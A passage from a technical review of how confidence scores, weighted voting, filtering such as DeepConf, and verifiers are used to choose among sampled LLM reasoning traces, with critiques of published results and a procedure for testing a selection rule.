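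Kim and Kim also see it as an advantage that disruptions hurt the contrastive score more than self-certainty. In the first version, with the small scorer, the contrastive score lost 4.0 points on average and self-certainty lost 2.2. A larger loss is expected if the score relies on connections, but also if it is just less stable, which it may be because subtracting two closely related quantities tends to leave a noisy remainder. The larger loss counts in the score's favour only if the score also chooses better when nothing is disrupted.

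### Grading the confident traces

Pathak and colleagues measured the reasoning itself. They drew 16 samples per problem from nine open-weight models on six benchmarks covering arithmetic, algebra, competition maths, science and common sense. GPT-4o-mini acted as judge. It read the question, the model's output and the right answer, and gave grades from 1 to 5 for four qualities:

- *faithfulness*, meaning that the reasoning is consistent and makes no unjustified leaps;
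- *coherence*, meaning that each step follows smoothly from the last;
- *utility*, meaning that every step is correct and helps to solve the problem;
- *factuality*, meaning that the claims are true and fit the problem as stated.

The average of the four, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, is the trace's reasoning score.

For their main measure, they pooled all of a model's samples on a benchmark, ranked them by confidence, and graded the reasoning in randomly chosen samples from each of the five most confident tenths. The table shows how the average reasoning score changes as the selection narrows to the most confident samples. Its last column comes from a separate experiment, described below, that compares samples for the same question.

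| Model | All samples | Top 50% | Top 10% | Gain within a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 63.1 | 72.2 | 79.9 | +7.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 77.1 | 85.7 | 88.5 | +5.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.9 | 74.0 | 76.3 | +3.5 |
| Phi-4 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 74.2 | +2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8 | 58.7 | 63.1 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 74.4 | 76.9 | 73.8 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2 | 67.5 | 68.1 | −9.2 |
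| Gemma-7B | 41.7 | 40.1 | 26.3 | −12.3 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 77.4 | 81.5 | 69.7 | −13.4 |

The larger DeepSeek model and Phi-4-Reasoning produce reasoning of about the same quality overall. The quality differs widely between their most confident samples, even though Phi-4-Reasoning is slightly more accurate on those.

The most confident tenth of Phi-4-Reasoning's samples are right 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for its samples overall, so a rise in wrong answers can't explain why the reasoning score falls in that tenth. This is the clearest sign in the study that selecting by confidence can favour right answers and poor reasoning at the same time.

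However, about 70% of the fall in Phi-4-Reasoning's six-benchmark average comes from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Its score there drops from 65.6 for all samples to 33.4 for the most confident tenth. On GPQA and a set of algebra questions, its most confident samples score higher than its samples in general.

A low reasoning score doesn't always mean unsound reasoning either. Repetition lowers the grades, and many of this model's confident traces end in loops. The trace that divides 249 pages by 3 days and then repeats itself got 1 for utility, 1 for coherence and 2 for faithfulness, although the division fully supports the answer. The physics trace that names the right option without deriving it got 2 for all three. The two traces still have the same average, because the first got 5 for factuality and the physics trace got 3. The average can therefore fail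 to distinguish a sound solution followed by repetition from a right answer given without reasoning.

### Choosing within one question

The most confident tenth of samples is taken from a pool covering many problems, and on average more than a third of those problems contribute no sample to it. A pipeline still has to answer them, but the pooled score leaves out the reasoning in those answers.

Pathak and colleagues checked whether the top tenth consists mostly of easy problems. On MATH-500, problems at the hardest level make up 26.8% of the benchmark and 21.2% of the selected traces, so the selection favours easier problems only modestly. They also report that 22.3% of selected traces came from problems the model solved at most four times in 16, against 16.4% from problems it solved every time. We can't tell whether these shares are high or low without knowing how common each kind of problem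 is in the whole pool.

Their within-question experiment avoids the problem. They took 50 questions for each combination of model and benchmark. For each question, the judge graded the most confident of the 16 samples and another drawn at random from the remaining 15. The difference between the two grades is the selection gain in reasoning quality, shown in the last column of the table.

Picking the most confident sample gave better reasoning than picking one at random for four models and worse reasoning for five. The average difference across all nine was −2.6 points. Pathak and colleagues don't give margins of error for individual models, but the spread of grades elsewhere in their results suggests a standard error of about 2 points each. The gains and losses of 2 to 4 points may therefore be noise. The losses of 9 to 13 points almost certainly aren't, and the gains for the two DeepSeek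 models probably aren't either.

Confidence was a better guide to reasoning quality when samples from different questions were pooled than within a single question. In the pooled samples, Llama's score rose by 4.4 points between the top half and the top tenth, but within a question its most confident sample had slightly worse reasoning than a random one. For the DeepSeek models, the pooled top tenth beat the average sample by 11 and 17 points, while picking the most confident sample within a question gained 5 and 8. Part of the pooled advantage probably comes from which questions reached the top tenth.

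The link between confidence and right answers can mislead in the same way. Pathak and colleagues compared the confidence of right and wrong samples over whole benchmarks. Right samples were clearly more confident for the larger DeepSeek model on GSM8K. For Llama on GPQA, right and wrong samples had nearly the same confidence, and for Qwen2.5-Math on simple word problems, wrong samples were more confident on average. Phi-4's wrong samples were more confident on all six benchmarks, yet its most confident sample for a question had slightly better reasoning than a random sample for the same question. Across all 54 combinations of model and benchmark, the separation between right and wrong samples barely predicted the selection gain (a correlation of 0.10).

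Even the within-question gain doesn't measure unsound reasoning behind right answers alone, because the judge graded samples with wrong answers too. Gemma's loss may come largely from wrong answers, since only 15.1% of its most confident tenth of samples were right, compared with 27.9% of all its samples. A cleaner comparison would use only questions where both the most confident sample and the random one are right.

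### How far to trust the judge

All of these scores depend on GPT-4o-mini's grading. Pathak and colleagues compared its grades with those of two stronger models and ten human annotators, on 500 samples in each case. Its grades were within one point of GPT-4o's 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 75% and the humans' 78%. This is a lenient test on a five-point scale, because a judge that always gave a 3 would be within one point of every 2, 3 and 4. Its grades exactly matched GPT-4o's 50% of the time and Claude's 41%.

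The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human grades, which is better evidence that they separate good traces from bad ones. But only one person graded each sample, so nobody knows how closely two people would have agreed.

The judge also had the right answer. This helps it spot errors, but it may lead it to overrate a sloppy trace that reaches the right answer and underrate a careful one with an error in the last line. The human check can't detect this bias because the annotators saw the right answer too.

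*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends mechanical checks over judgements of plausibility wherever possible. Such checks include recomputing the arithmetic in a solution, running a formal proof through a checker and replaying the tool calls in an agent's record. GPT-4o-mini's grades are judgements of plausibility, though a program could have tested many of the steps, at least in the arithmetic benchmarks.

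Pathak and colleagues had a second judge from a different company, Claude Haiku 4.5, regrade all 5,400 traces in the within-question experiment. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.825, which makes it less likely that the results depend on the choice of judge. The pooled score for a model's top tenth correlated with its selection gain at 0.49 under the original judge and 0.37 under the new one. These correlations are moderate and partly arithmetic, because the gain equals the quality of the top sample minus that of a random one, so any measure of top-sample quality will tend to rise with it. Pathak and colleagues acknowledge this for the single most confident trace, and it also applies to the top tenth.

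### Does reinforcement learning explain the difference?

Pathak and colleagues noticed that the models whose reasoning scores rise towards the top of the confidence ranking had all gone through reinforcement learning after their initial training, while the models whose scores fall had not. They call this only suggestive, because the models also differ in size, design and training data.

The pattern is weaker than it sounds because the two clearest cases of improvement, the DeepSeek models, may not have been trained with reinforcement learning. Pathak and colleagues say that both were trained by *distillation*, in which a small model learns to imitate text written by a larger one. DeepSeek trained the larger model, R1, with reinforcement learning, but imitation is ordinary supervised training, which doesn't reward the small model for its own successful attempts. The two models therefore don't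 fit the claim as stated unless DeepSeek added a separate round of reinforcement learning. The benefit might still pass from R1 to the smaller models through the text they learn from, but that is a different hypothesis and would need its own test.

Which models count as rising or falling is also debatable. Pathak and colleagues list the two DeepSeek models and Qwen3-4B as improving and describe Llama as nearly flat. Yet between the top half and the top tenth, Llama's score rises by 4.4 points, more than the larger DeepSeek model's (2.8) or Qwen3-4B's (2.3). With nine models, two of them closely related, reclassifying one changes the overall pattern considerably.

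Other work suggests that training matters, but doesn't show that reinforcement learning always helps. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that the relationship between confidence and correctness can reverse when a model's training changes. The paper therefore advises rechecking whether a confidence signal distinguishes productive reasoning from learned repetition. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, reinforcement learning either strengthened the link between self-certainty and correct answers or severely damaged the model, depending on the reward and how they computed it.

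A proper test would train several copies of one model on the same problems, some with reinforcement learning and some by imitation, and then compare their within-question gains.

### Single steps and whole proofs

Some evidence from individual steps is more favourable to confidence as a sign of sound reasoning. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) sampled 16 responses to each MATH-500 problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, split them into steps and ranked the steps by average log-probability. It then compared this ranking with the scores of a process reward model. Agreement, measured by nDCG, was 0.90, which the paper describes as strong.

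nDCG runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most weight to the top of a ranking, but 0 is not what a random order would get. Suppose a solution has nine good steps and one bad one, graded 1 and 0. Over the full list, a random order scores 0.96 on average, and even putting the bad step first scores 0.83. Without a random baseline for the actual data, 0.90 could mean close agreement or hardly any. And since the comparison is with another model's scores, agreement wouldn't prove that the steps are sound.

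*Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) reports moderate correlations between token confidence and model-graded reasoning quality in debates about student essays. The study covers two sets of essays and one family of models. It describes confidence as a useful extra signal but warns against relying on it alone, partly because a model acting as judge may simply agree with other models.

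Proofs would make a better test, because they are graded on their reasoning and a lucky final answer gets no credit. But the best-known selection results for proofs use graders instead of confidence. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, best-of-n selection raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to 36%, and a method that ranked the candidates raised it to 47%.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares ways of choosing among up to 16 proofs by o3 for each of 29 problems, using human scores to judge the choices. A grader that scored each proof separately chose better than methods that compared proofs in pairs. It also needed less computation, since comparing every pair among 16 proofs takes 120 comparisons. To test directly whether confidence favours sound arguments, people could grade the most confident proof for each problem and another picked at random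 from the same pool.

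## Combining confidence with voting and filtering

In the earlier example where 60% of samples were right and 1% were confidently wrong, top-confidence selection failed in almost half of all pools of 64. A majority vote is much less likely to fail, because a wrong answer would have to appear more often than the right one, which has about 38 votes.

Voting offers this protection because correct samples agree, while unrelated mistakes tend to lead to different answers. But a plain vote ignores the confidence scores, which often help show which samples are correct. Researchers have tried to use both, either by giving confident samples more votes or by removing unconfident samples before the vote.

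### Votes weighted by rank

Kang and colleagues propose a method called Borda voting, after an election system in which each place in a voter's ranking is worth a set number of points. The pipeline ranks the N samples by confidence and gives the sample at rank r

votes = (N − r + 1)^p

Each sample's votes go to its final answer, and the answer with the most votes wins. The exponent p controls how much the ranking matters. At p = 0, every sample has one vote, so the method is a plain majority vote. When p is large enough, the top-ranked sample has more votes than all the others combined, so the method becomes top-confidence selection.

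In the eight-sample pool from the first section, the answers from most to least confident were B, A, A, C, A, C, C, C. The correct answer was A. At p = 1, the samples get 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes in that order, so A gets 7 + 6 + 4 = 17 votes.

| p | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | C |
| 0.3 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 5.2 | C |
| 1 | 17 | 8 | 11 | A |
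| 5 | 25,607 | 32,768 | 3,401 | B |

In this example, a moderate weighting picks the right answer, while the plain vote and top-confidence selection both pick wrong ones. If C were the right answer, the calculation would be the same, but the plain vote would be correct and weighting with p = 1 would replace its answer with a wrong one. Weighting improves accuracy only if it corrects wrong majorities more often than it overturns right ones.

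Borda voting improves only slightly on a plain vote. Kang and colleagues ranked samples from the small Llama model by self-certainty. On MATH, the best value of p raised accuracy from 58.60% to 59.08% with 8 samples and from 63.40% to 64.10% with 64. On GSM8K, the gains were 0.15 and 0.08 points. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best p after seeing the results on the same questions. Averaged over four benchmarks and two pool sizes, accuracy was 56.15% for the plain vote, 56.51% for Borda voting with p = 1.2 and 55.67% with p = 2. Picking the most confident sample averaged 52.71%, so nearly all of Borda voting's advantage over that method comes from voting itself.

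The best p on MATH rose from 0.5 with 8 samples to 1.2 with 64. As a rule of thumb, Kang and colleagues suggest a p of 0.3 for up to 16 samples and 1.2 for 32 or more. In the eight-sample pool, a p of 0.3 is too low to overturn the majority's wrong answer.

Some of the gain in small pools comes from breaking ties. With four samples from the distilled Llama reasoning model, p = 0.3 raised accuracy from 83.64% to 84.79%. This setting gives the samples 1.52, 1.39, 1.23 and 1 votes, so any two outweigh any one, and the weighting can't overturn an answer that leads the plain vote. The whole gain with four samples must therefore come from breaking ties. With 64 samples, where ties are less common, the same setting added only 0.18 percentage points in a single run.

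Adding up the confidence scores for each answer is simpler than using ranks, and with self-certainty it worked almost as well on MATH (63.51% with 64 samples). But sums depend on the scale of the score. Average log-probabilities are negative, so an answer with three samples at −0.1 would total −0.3 and lose to an answer with a single sample at −0.2. Ranks avoid this problem, but they treat a tiny gap between two samples the same as a large one.

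### Votes weighted by the size of the score

Taubenfeld and colleagues use the gaps too, in a method they call confidence-informed self-consistency. If sample i has confidence score cᵢ, its vote has the weight

weightᵢ = exp(cᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all samples for the same question. The answer with the largest total weight wins. T resembles the temperature used in sampling but is a separate setting. A very large T gives every sample nearly the same weight, as in a plain vote, while a T close to zero gives almost all the weight to the most confident sample.

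Under this rule, one sample outweighs k samples that have equal scores if its score exceeds theirs by more than T · log k. For example, one sample might have a P(True) score of 0.99, while two samples that share a different answer each have 0.90. At T = 1, the first sample has only 1.09 times the weight of each of the others, so their answer wins. At T = 0.1, it has 2.46 times the weight of each, so its own answer wins.

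The right T depends on how widely the scores are spread, so the researchers tuned it separately for each model and score, using a tenth of the questions and their known answers. A team without labelled questions can't do this.

They tested three sizes each of Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Mistral's models, from 2 billion to 123 billion parameters. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks). The table shows the average number of samples a plain vote needed to match a weighted vote, and the weighted vote's accuracy gain when both used ten samples.

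| Confidence score | To match 5 weighted samples | To match 10 weighted samples | Relative accuracy gain at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 8.4 | 18.6 | 1.1% |
| Response probability | 6.5 | 14.6 | 0.8% |
| Stated 0 to 100 | 6.4 | 14.4 | 0.4% |
| Stated 0 or 1 | 6.1 | 11.1 | 0.2% |

With P(True), weighting therefore saved 41% of the samples at the smaller budget and 46% at the larger one. Using the raw scores as weights, without the formula above, saved only 32% at the larger budget, because P(True) scores tend to be close together.

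The 46% saving and the 1.1% gain in accuracy describe the same improvement. The saving is the larger figure because the accuracy of a plain vote rises slowly after the first few samples, so gaining another 1% takes many more. Weighting is therefore much more useful to a team that wants the same accuracy with less computation than to one that wants higher accuracy. The saving may be an underestimate, since the researchers counted 31 samples whenever a plain vote over 30 samples did not match the weighted vote's accuracy.

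To look for a link between confidence and reasoning, two doctoral students read 90 responses to MMLU-Pro questions without seeing the confidence scores or the right answers, and marked any pattern that made them doubt the model's answer. They found such a pattern in 67% of the low-confidence responses and 33% of the high-confidence ones. This difference is encouraging, but it may not hold for ordinary questions, because the weighted and plain votes disagreed on every question in the sample. One common pattern was a final answer that was not among the options, which is weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning.

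### Filtering before the vote

DeepConf, which Fu and colleagues introduce in *Deep Think with Confidence*, removes low-confidence samples instead of only reducing their weight. It draws a large pool of traces, typically 512, and scores each one with a measure such as tail confidence. It then keeps the most confident 10% (about 51 of 512) or 90% and takes a confidence-weighted vote among them.

Voting after filtering protects better against confidently wrong samples than top-confidence selection does. In the example where 1% of samples are confidently wrong, they make up about 10% of those that survive the stricter filter, so they lose the vote if most of the other survivors are right. A wrong answer that always ranks first would need to make up more than about 5% of all samples to win more than half the votes. This protection depends on having a large pool, because keeping 10% of ten samples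 leaves only the most confident one.

For each problem, Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 traces, drew 512 of them at random and repeated the draw 64 times. AIME25 and HMMT25 in the table each contain 30 problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition. DeepSeek-8B is a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The filter ranks traces by tail confidence.

| Model and benchmark | Plain vote | Keep 90% | Keep 10% |
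|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT25 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME25 | 82.3% | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME25 | 82.6% | 82.7% | 75.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME25 | 97.0% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT25 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The stricter filter helps one model on HMMT25 and hurts another. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to high confidence in wrong answers. When they filtered GPT-OSS-120B by average confidence over the whole trace, its accuracy on HMMT25 fell further, to 80.3%.

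Each problem is worth 3.3 points on a 30-problem benchmark, so DeepSeek-8B's gain on HMMT25 is about four problems and GPT-OSS-120B's loss in the table is about one. Repeating the draw 64 times reduces the effect of luck in picking traces, but the benchmark still has only 30 problems.

Keeping only the 10% of samples with the highest tail confidence improved accuracy in 16 of the 23 combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in 6. Average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.5%, but about four-fifths of the net gain came from DeepSeek-8B. The other four models gained only about 0.4 points on average.

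Keeping 90% of traces is safer but does little. With traces ranked by lowest group confidence, this filter changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.7 points across 20 combinations, with an average gain of 0.17 points. The stricter filter changed accuracy by between −4.7 and +9.4 points, with gains in 12 combinations and losses in 8.

Weighting without a filter had almost no effect in these tests, probably because DeepConf uses the raw scores as weights. A trace with a score of 15 gets only 7% more weight than one with 14. Taubenfeld and colleagues' formula can turn the same gap into a much larger difference in weight.

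### Stopping weak traces early

Filtering finished traces saves no computation, because the model has already written them. DeepConf therefore has a second version that works while the model is writing:

1. The model completes 16 traces for the question, and the pipeline records the lowest group confidence of each.
2. The pipeline sets a threshold that the most confident 10% or 90% of these traces would pass.
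3. It stops any later trace as soon as the average confidence of its current 2,048-token window falls below the threshold.
4. It stops drawing traces once one answer holds 95% of the weighted vote, or once it reaches 512 traces.

On the competition problems, the strict version used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a plain vote over 512 full traces, and its accuracy ranged from 0.9 points lower to 7.8 points higher. The milder version used 19% to 59% fewer tokens with almost no change in accuracy.

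Much of the saving comes from step 4, which depends mainly on agreement between samples. For Qwen3-32B on AIME24, the 2024 counterpart of AIME25, the plain vote used 200 million tokens. Cutting off weak traces reduced this to 194 million in the milder version and 140 million in the strict one, and adding the 95% rule reduced it further to 88 million and 66 million. Stopping once the answers agreed therefore accounted for 106 million of the 112 million tokens saved in the milder version, and 74 million of the 134 million saved in the strict one. Since the weights hardly differ, a plain vote with the same stopping rule would probably save nearly as much.

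### Later tests

In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) asks whether DeepConf's lowest group confidence mostly measures trace length. Mallappa tested a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with 16 traces for each of 200 MATH-500 and 300 GSM8K problems. Ranking traces from shortest to longest separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the confidence score did on GSM8K. On MATH-500 it did better, with a within-question AUROC of 0.715, against 0.585 for confidence. After Mallappa removed the part of the confidence score that length could explain, its AUROC fell close to chance, at 0.486 on MATH-500 and 0.520 on GSM8K.

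An experiment within single traces confirms that this score puts long traces at a disadvantage. When Mallappa extended the scored part of each MATH-500 trace from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest group confidence fell by 0.74 on average. Shuffling the tokens reduced the fall to 0.15, so most of the fall comes from slow drifts in confidence along the trace.

No filter consistently beat the plain vote in these tests. On MATH-500, even a perfect filter could have gained only one problem, because the vote was right on 92.0% of the problems and at least one trace was right on 92.5%. The lack of a consistent gain on GSM8K is more informative, because the vote was right on 91.0% of the problems there and at least one trace was right on 98.0%. The simplest alternative to early stopping is to draw fewer traces. With half the full compute on MATH-500, this gave 90.0% accuracy, compared with 88.4%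 for the best confidence-based rule, but the study is too small to establish a difference of that size.

Mallappa points out that DeepConf achieved its gains with larger models, longer traces and harder problems, where the link between length and correctness may differ. Mallappa's study can't show that those gains are due to length, but it gives a good reason to compare any confidence filter with one that simply keeps the shorter traces.

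In a broader test, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) evaluated several scores with five reasoning models on three maths benchmarks and one science benchmark, in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*. The table gives the lowest and highest within-question AUROC across the four benchmarks.

| Model | Self-certainty | Tail confidence | P(True) | Prefix consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
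| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55–0.66 | 0.57–0.73 | 0.53–0.57 | 0.64–0.72 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.48–0.57 | 0.56–0.66 | 0.58–0.67 | 0.71–0.74 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 0.41–0.66 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.49–0.58 | 0.63–0.80 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 0.46–0.61 | 0.49–0.67 | 0.62–0.72 | 0.54–0.65 |
| Ministral3-14B | 0.32–0.41 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.44–0.48 | 0.65–0.76 |

For Ministral3-14B, all three confidence scores in the table are below 0.5 on every benchmark, so wrong samples tend to have higher scores than right ones. Giving confident samples more votes then shifts the vote toward wrong answers. Reversing the ranking would help, but a team would need questions with known answers to discover that the ranking should be reversed.

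The last column is a score the researchers propose. They cut each trace off after 75% of its tokens, have the model write the rest again and check whether it reaches the same answer. The model repeats right answers more often than wrong ones. To come within 1% of the plain vote's full gain over a single sample, the plain vote needed a median of 4.6 times as many tokens as a vote weighted by this score. The weighted vote's total includes the tokens used for rewriting. As with the savings that Taubenfeld and colleagues report, the ratio looks large partly because the plain vote improves slowly near its limit.

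Prefix consistency is another measure of agreement, since it compares answers and doesn't use token probabilities. Its success suggests that how reliably a model reaches the same answer again is often more informative than its confidence in the text it generated.

Other results vary with the size of the pool and the model. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used 128 traces per question and found that DeepConf-style scores changed the vote only marginally, except when the filter kept just 10%. The paper treats the weaker results as specific to the smaller pool, in which the strict filter leaves only about 13 votes. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) introduces a successor that uses changes in confidence along a trace. It reports average gains of 5.4% over a plain vote and 1.7% over DeepConf with tail confidence,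 though these figures come from the method's developers.

With a very small model, changing the sampling temperature may matter more than weighting votes by confidence. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, tested a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with eight samples. Accuracy was 33.4% with DeepConf, 32.2% with self-certainty and 31.6% with a plain vote at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 raised the plain vote's accuracy to 41.3%. The confidence methods probably also ran at temperature 1, since their accuracy was close to the plain vote's at that setting. They might therefore have improved at 0.6 too.

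### When most samples make the same mistake

Voting can only protect against errors made by a minority of the samples. The samples for a question are separate random draws, but they come from the same model, so they share its gaps in knowledge and its tendency to misread a phrase.

Accuracy can fall as the pool grows, because a larger pool makes the vote more likely to settle on the model's most common answer, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a sample is right 85% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Average accuracy is 62.5% with one sample and 64.6% with a vote of three, but falls to 60.6% with 15 samples. It approaches 50% as the pool grows further, because the vote becomes almost certain to be right on the easier questions and wrong on the harder ones. Fu and colleagues cite *Are More LLM Calls All You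 Need?* (2024) for the observation that voting often levels off or gets worse with more samples.

Shared errors are common on hard benchmarks. When Iwase and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B on a set of olympiad-level science questions, a single sample was right 33.8% of the time, and the accuracy of majority voting levelled off at 50.0%. The most common answer in a pool of 128 samples was therefore wrong for about half the questions, and drawing more samples would not have helped.

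Weighting votes by confidence can correct the answer to some of these questions. In a large pool, a weighted vote returns the answer with the highest product of its share of the samples and their average weight. If 50% of samples give one wrong answer and 30% give the right one, the right samples need at least 5/3 of the average weight of the wrong ones. If there are only two answers and right samples have twice the average weight of wrong ones, the right answer wins with more than a third of the samples, whereas an unweighted vote would require more than half.

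Iwase and colleagues prove a version of this result for prefix consistency. Let r_C be the chance that the model reproduces a right answer after the cut, and r_W the chance that it reproduces a wrong one. If there are two possible answers and the pool is large enough, the weighted vote returns the right one when its share of the samples is more than

r_W / (r_C + r_W)

On the science questions, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 66.0% of its right answers and 22.3% of its wrong ones, so the required share is about 25%. For Nemotron2-9B, the rates were 45.0% and 37.5%, so the required share is about 45%, barely better than for a plain vote. These shares are approximate because real questions have more than two possible answers and the rates vary between questions. The models also reproduced right answers less often on harder questions, where a plain vote is most often wrong.

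Errors made with high confidence are the hardest to correct this way. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced its wrong answers 61.7% of the time. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that mathematical errors may often be consistent miscalculations, which would lead to the same result again. If wrong samples are as confident as right ones, weighting votes by confidence can't change the outcome of a large vote. If wrong samples are more confident, weighting can make a wrong answer beat the correct majority answer.

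### What a verifier can add

A verifier can help in these cases because it uses information from outside the samples. It can run a program against tests, check a formal proof, look up a fact or score answers with a grader trained on labelled solutions. At least one sample still has to be correct, but it doesn't have to be common or given high confidence by the model.

Suppose 10% of the samples are right and the other 90% share one wrong answer. If a verifier accepts 95% of right samples and 5% of wrong ones, about 68% of the accepted samples will be right, and a vote among them will usually succeed. This assumes that the verifier's errors on the wrong samples are independent. If it makes the same mistake as the model and accepts the shared wrong answer every time, about 90% of the accepted samples will be wrong. A second model trained on similar data may well make that mistake, but a proof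 checker does not.

Language models acting as judges can miss many faults. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested 14 of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the work of research agents, which are models that search for information and write reports over many steps. Each judge scored an original record and a copy with one planted fault, and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score. The best success rates were 45.7% for faulty reasoning, 54.5% for misused tools and 47.5% for faults in the final report. Ties counted as failures, so a rate below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a judge did worse than random guessing. A judge that often gave both versions the same score would do badly without ever preferring the faulty one, though its ties wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

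A verifier can also overturn a correct vote. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), models carried out tasks on websites, and the pipeline chose among several proposed actions at each step. Using another model as an arbiter improved the average result over a plain vote. It helped most when the proposals differed, but it sometimes overrode a correct choice that most of them shared. Calling the arbiter only on steps where the proposals disagree avoids much of this harm and saves computation. However, proposals can also agree on a mistake, and this rule would skip those steps, where only outside information could reveal the error.

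### Tasks without a common answer

None of these votes works directly on essays, programs or other outputs that rarely match. Sometimes a pipeline can vote on a smaller step, as the web agents did when they voted on the next action instead of the whole task. To vote on programs, a pipeline can run them all on the same inputs and group those that give the same outputs, though programs in the same group can still share a bug. For short free-form answers, Mallappa notes that a pipeline would first have to group them by meaning.

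Confidence weighting made little difference even where the web agents could vote. On WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of website tasks, the best version of DeepConf completed 43.8% of the tasks, compared with 43.2% for the plain vote. On another benchmark, DeepConf scored between 18.3% and 24.7%, while a single arbiter scored 27.4%.

If nothing in the outputs can be compared, the pipeline has to use a confidence score, a verifier or universal self-consistency, in which the model chooses among the samples. Kang and colleagues cite evidence that universal self-consistency did worse on GSM8K with 16 samples than with 8. A verifier is the natural choice for code because code can be tested. For an essay, the verifier is usually another model, with the weaknesses described above.

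A pipeline that has only a confidence score can pick at random from the most confident tenth of the pool instead of always returning the top sample. Selection can then make a fault at most ten times as common as it was, however many samples the pipeline draws, whereas the limit for top-confidence selection rises with N. This also limits the benefit, since a rare but excellent sample becomes at most ten times as likely to be returned.

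## How to test a pipeline before relying on its choices

A confidence score that ranks one model's samples well can rank another model's worse samples above its better ones, so a published result is not enough reason to adopt a selection rule. A team has to test the rule with its own model, prompt and questions. The procedure below requires several hundred questions with known answers and one large batch of samples. After that, most of the work is arithmetic on stored results.

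### Before starting: can the pipeline get the score?

Access to a commercial model's token probabilities depends on the model and its settings. OpenAI's API reference lists an option to return log-probabilities with the model's messages, but the reasoning is available only in encrypted form. A customer can therefore score the visible answer but not the reasoning trace behind it.

Users report further gaps in support for log-probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user got probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off, but the same request failed on GPT-5.4-mini. Another user, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got an empty list whenever the output had to follow a fixed data format. Microsoft also hosts OpenAI's models, and its documentation shows a sample GPT-5 response without log-probabilities. In *OpenAI API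 compatibility and logprobs*, on Google's forum, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting them from Gemini 2.0 Flash through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. Someone replied that the interface did not yet support them for Gemini.

None of these reports covers GPT-6, and most come from individual users. The safest check is to send a few hundred requests to the exact model and settings the product will use, and count how many come back without a score. One user reports in *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response* that probabilities were missing only some of the time. Stated confidence can be missing too. When Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to state its confidence on one set of factual questions, 28% of its traces had no usable number. A pipeline that silently drops such samples chooses from fewer answers than the team thinks.

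If token probabilities are available only for the visible answer, the score may be weak, because the hidden reasoning has often determined the answer already. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, the average probability of the answer tokens separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.636, compared with 0.825 for the model's stated confidence. Both figures compare answers across questions, so they don't measure how well either score picks among samples for the same question.

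Without any token probabilities, a team can still take a majority vote, run a verifier or ask the model to rate its answers. If the service returns probabilities when reasoning is turned off, the team may also be able to use P(True). The model would then be rating without reasoning an answer it wrote with reasoning, so this score needs testing like any other.

### Step 1: collect questions and draw the pools

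The questions should be a random selection of real requests, or as close to that as the team can get. The team should split them into two sets now, one for choosing a rule and one for confirming it. Questions that share a template or source document belong in the same set.

For each question, the pipeline draws one large pool of samples and stores each sample's text, final answer, score, length and reason for stopping. With 500 questions and 64 samples each, that makes 32,000 samples, or 64 million tokens if the average sample has 2,000.

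A test with 8 samples per problem can't show which answers would rank as most confident in a pool of 64. Pathak and colleagues found that their nine models ranked almost the same with 8 samples per problem as with 16, but they were comparing the average quality of confident traces across models.

If a program marks the answers, someone should check a few hundred of its decisions by hand, as Xi and colleagues did with 700. A program that rejects correct answers because of their formatting can make every selection rule look equally bad.

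### Step 2: compare four accuracy curves

The next step is to use the stored pools to plot the accuracy of a random choice, the majority vote, the most confident answer and the oracle at N = 1, 4, 16 and 64. Taubenfeld and colleagues, for example, drew 30 samples per question and simulated each smaller sample size by drawing 500 random sets from them.

For top confidence, a formula can replace the random draws. If the pool has M samples and no ties, the sample at confidence rank r wins a random subset of size N with probability

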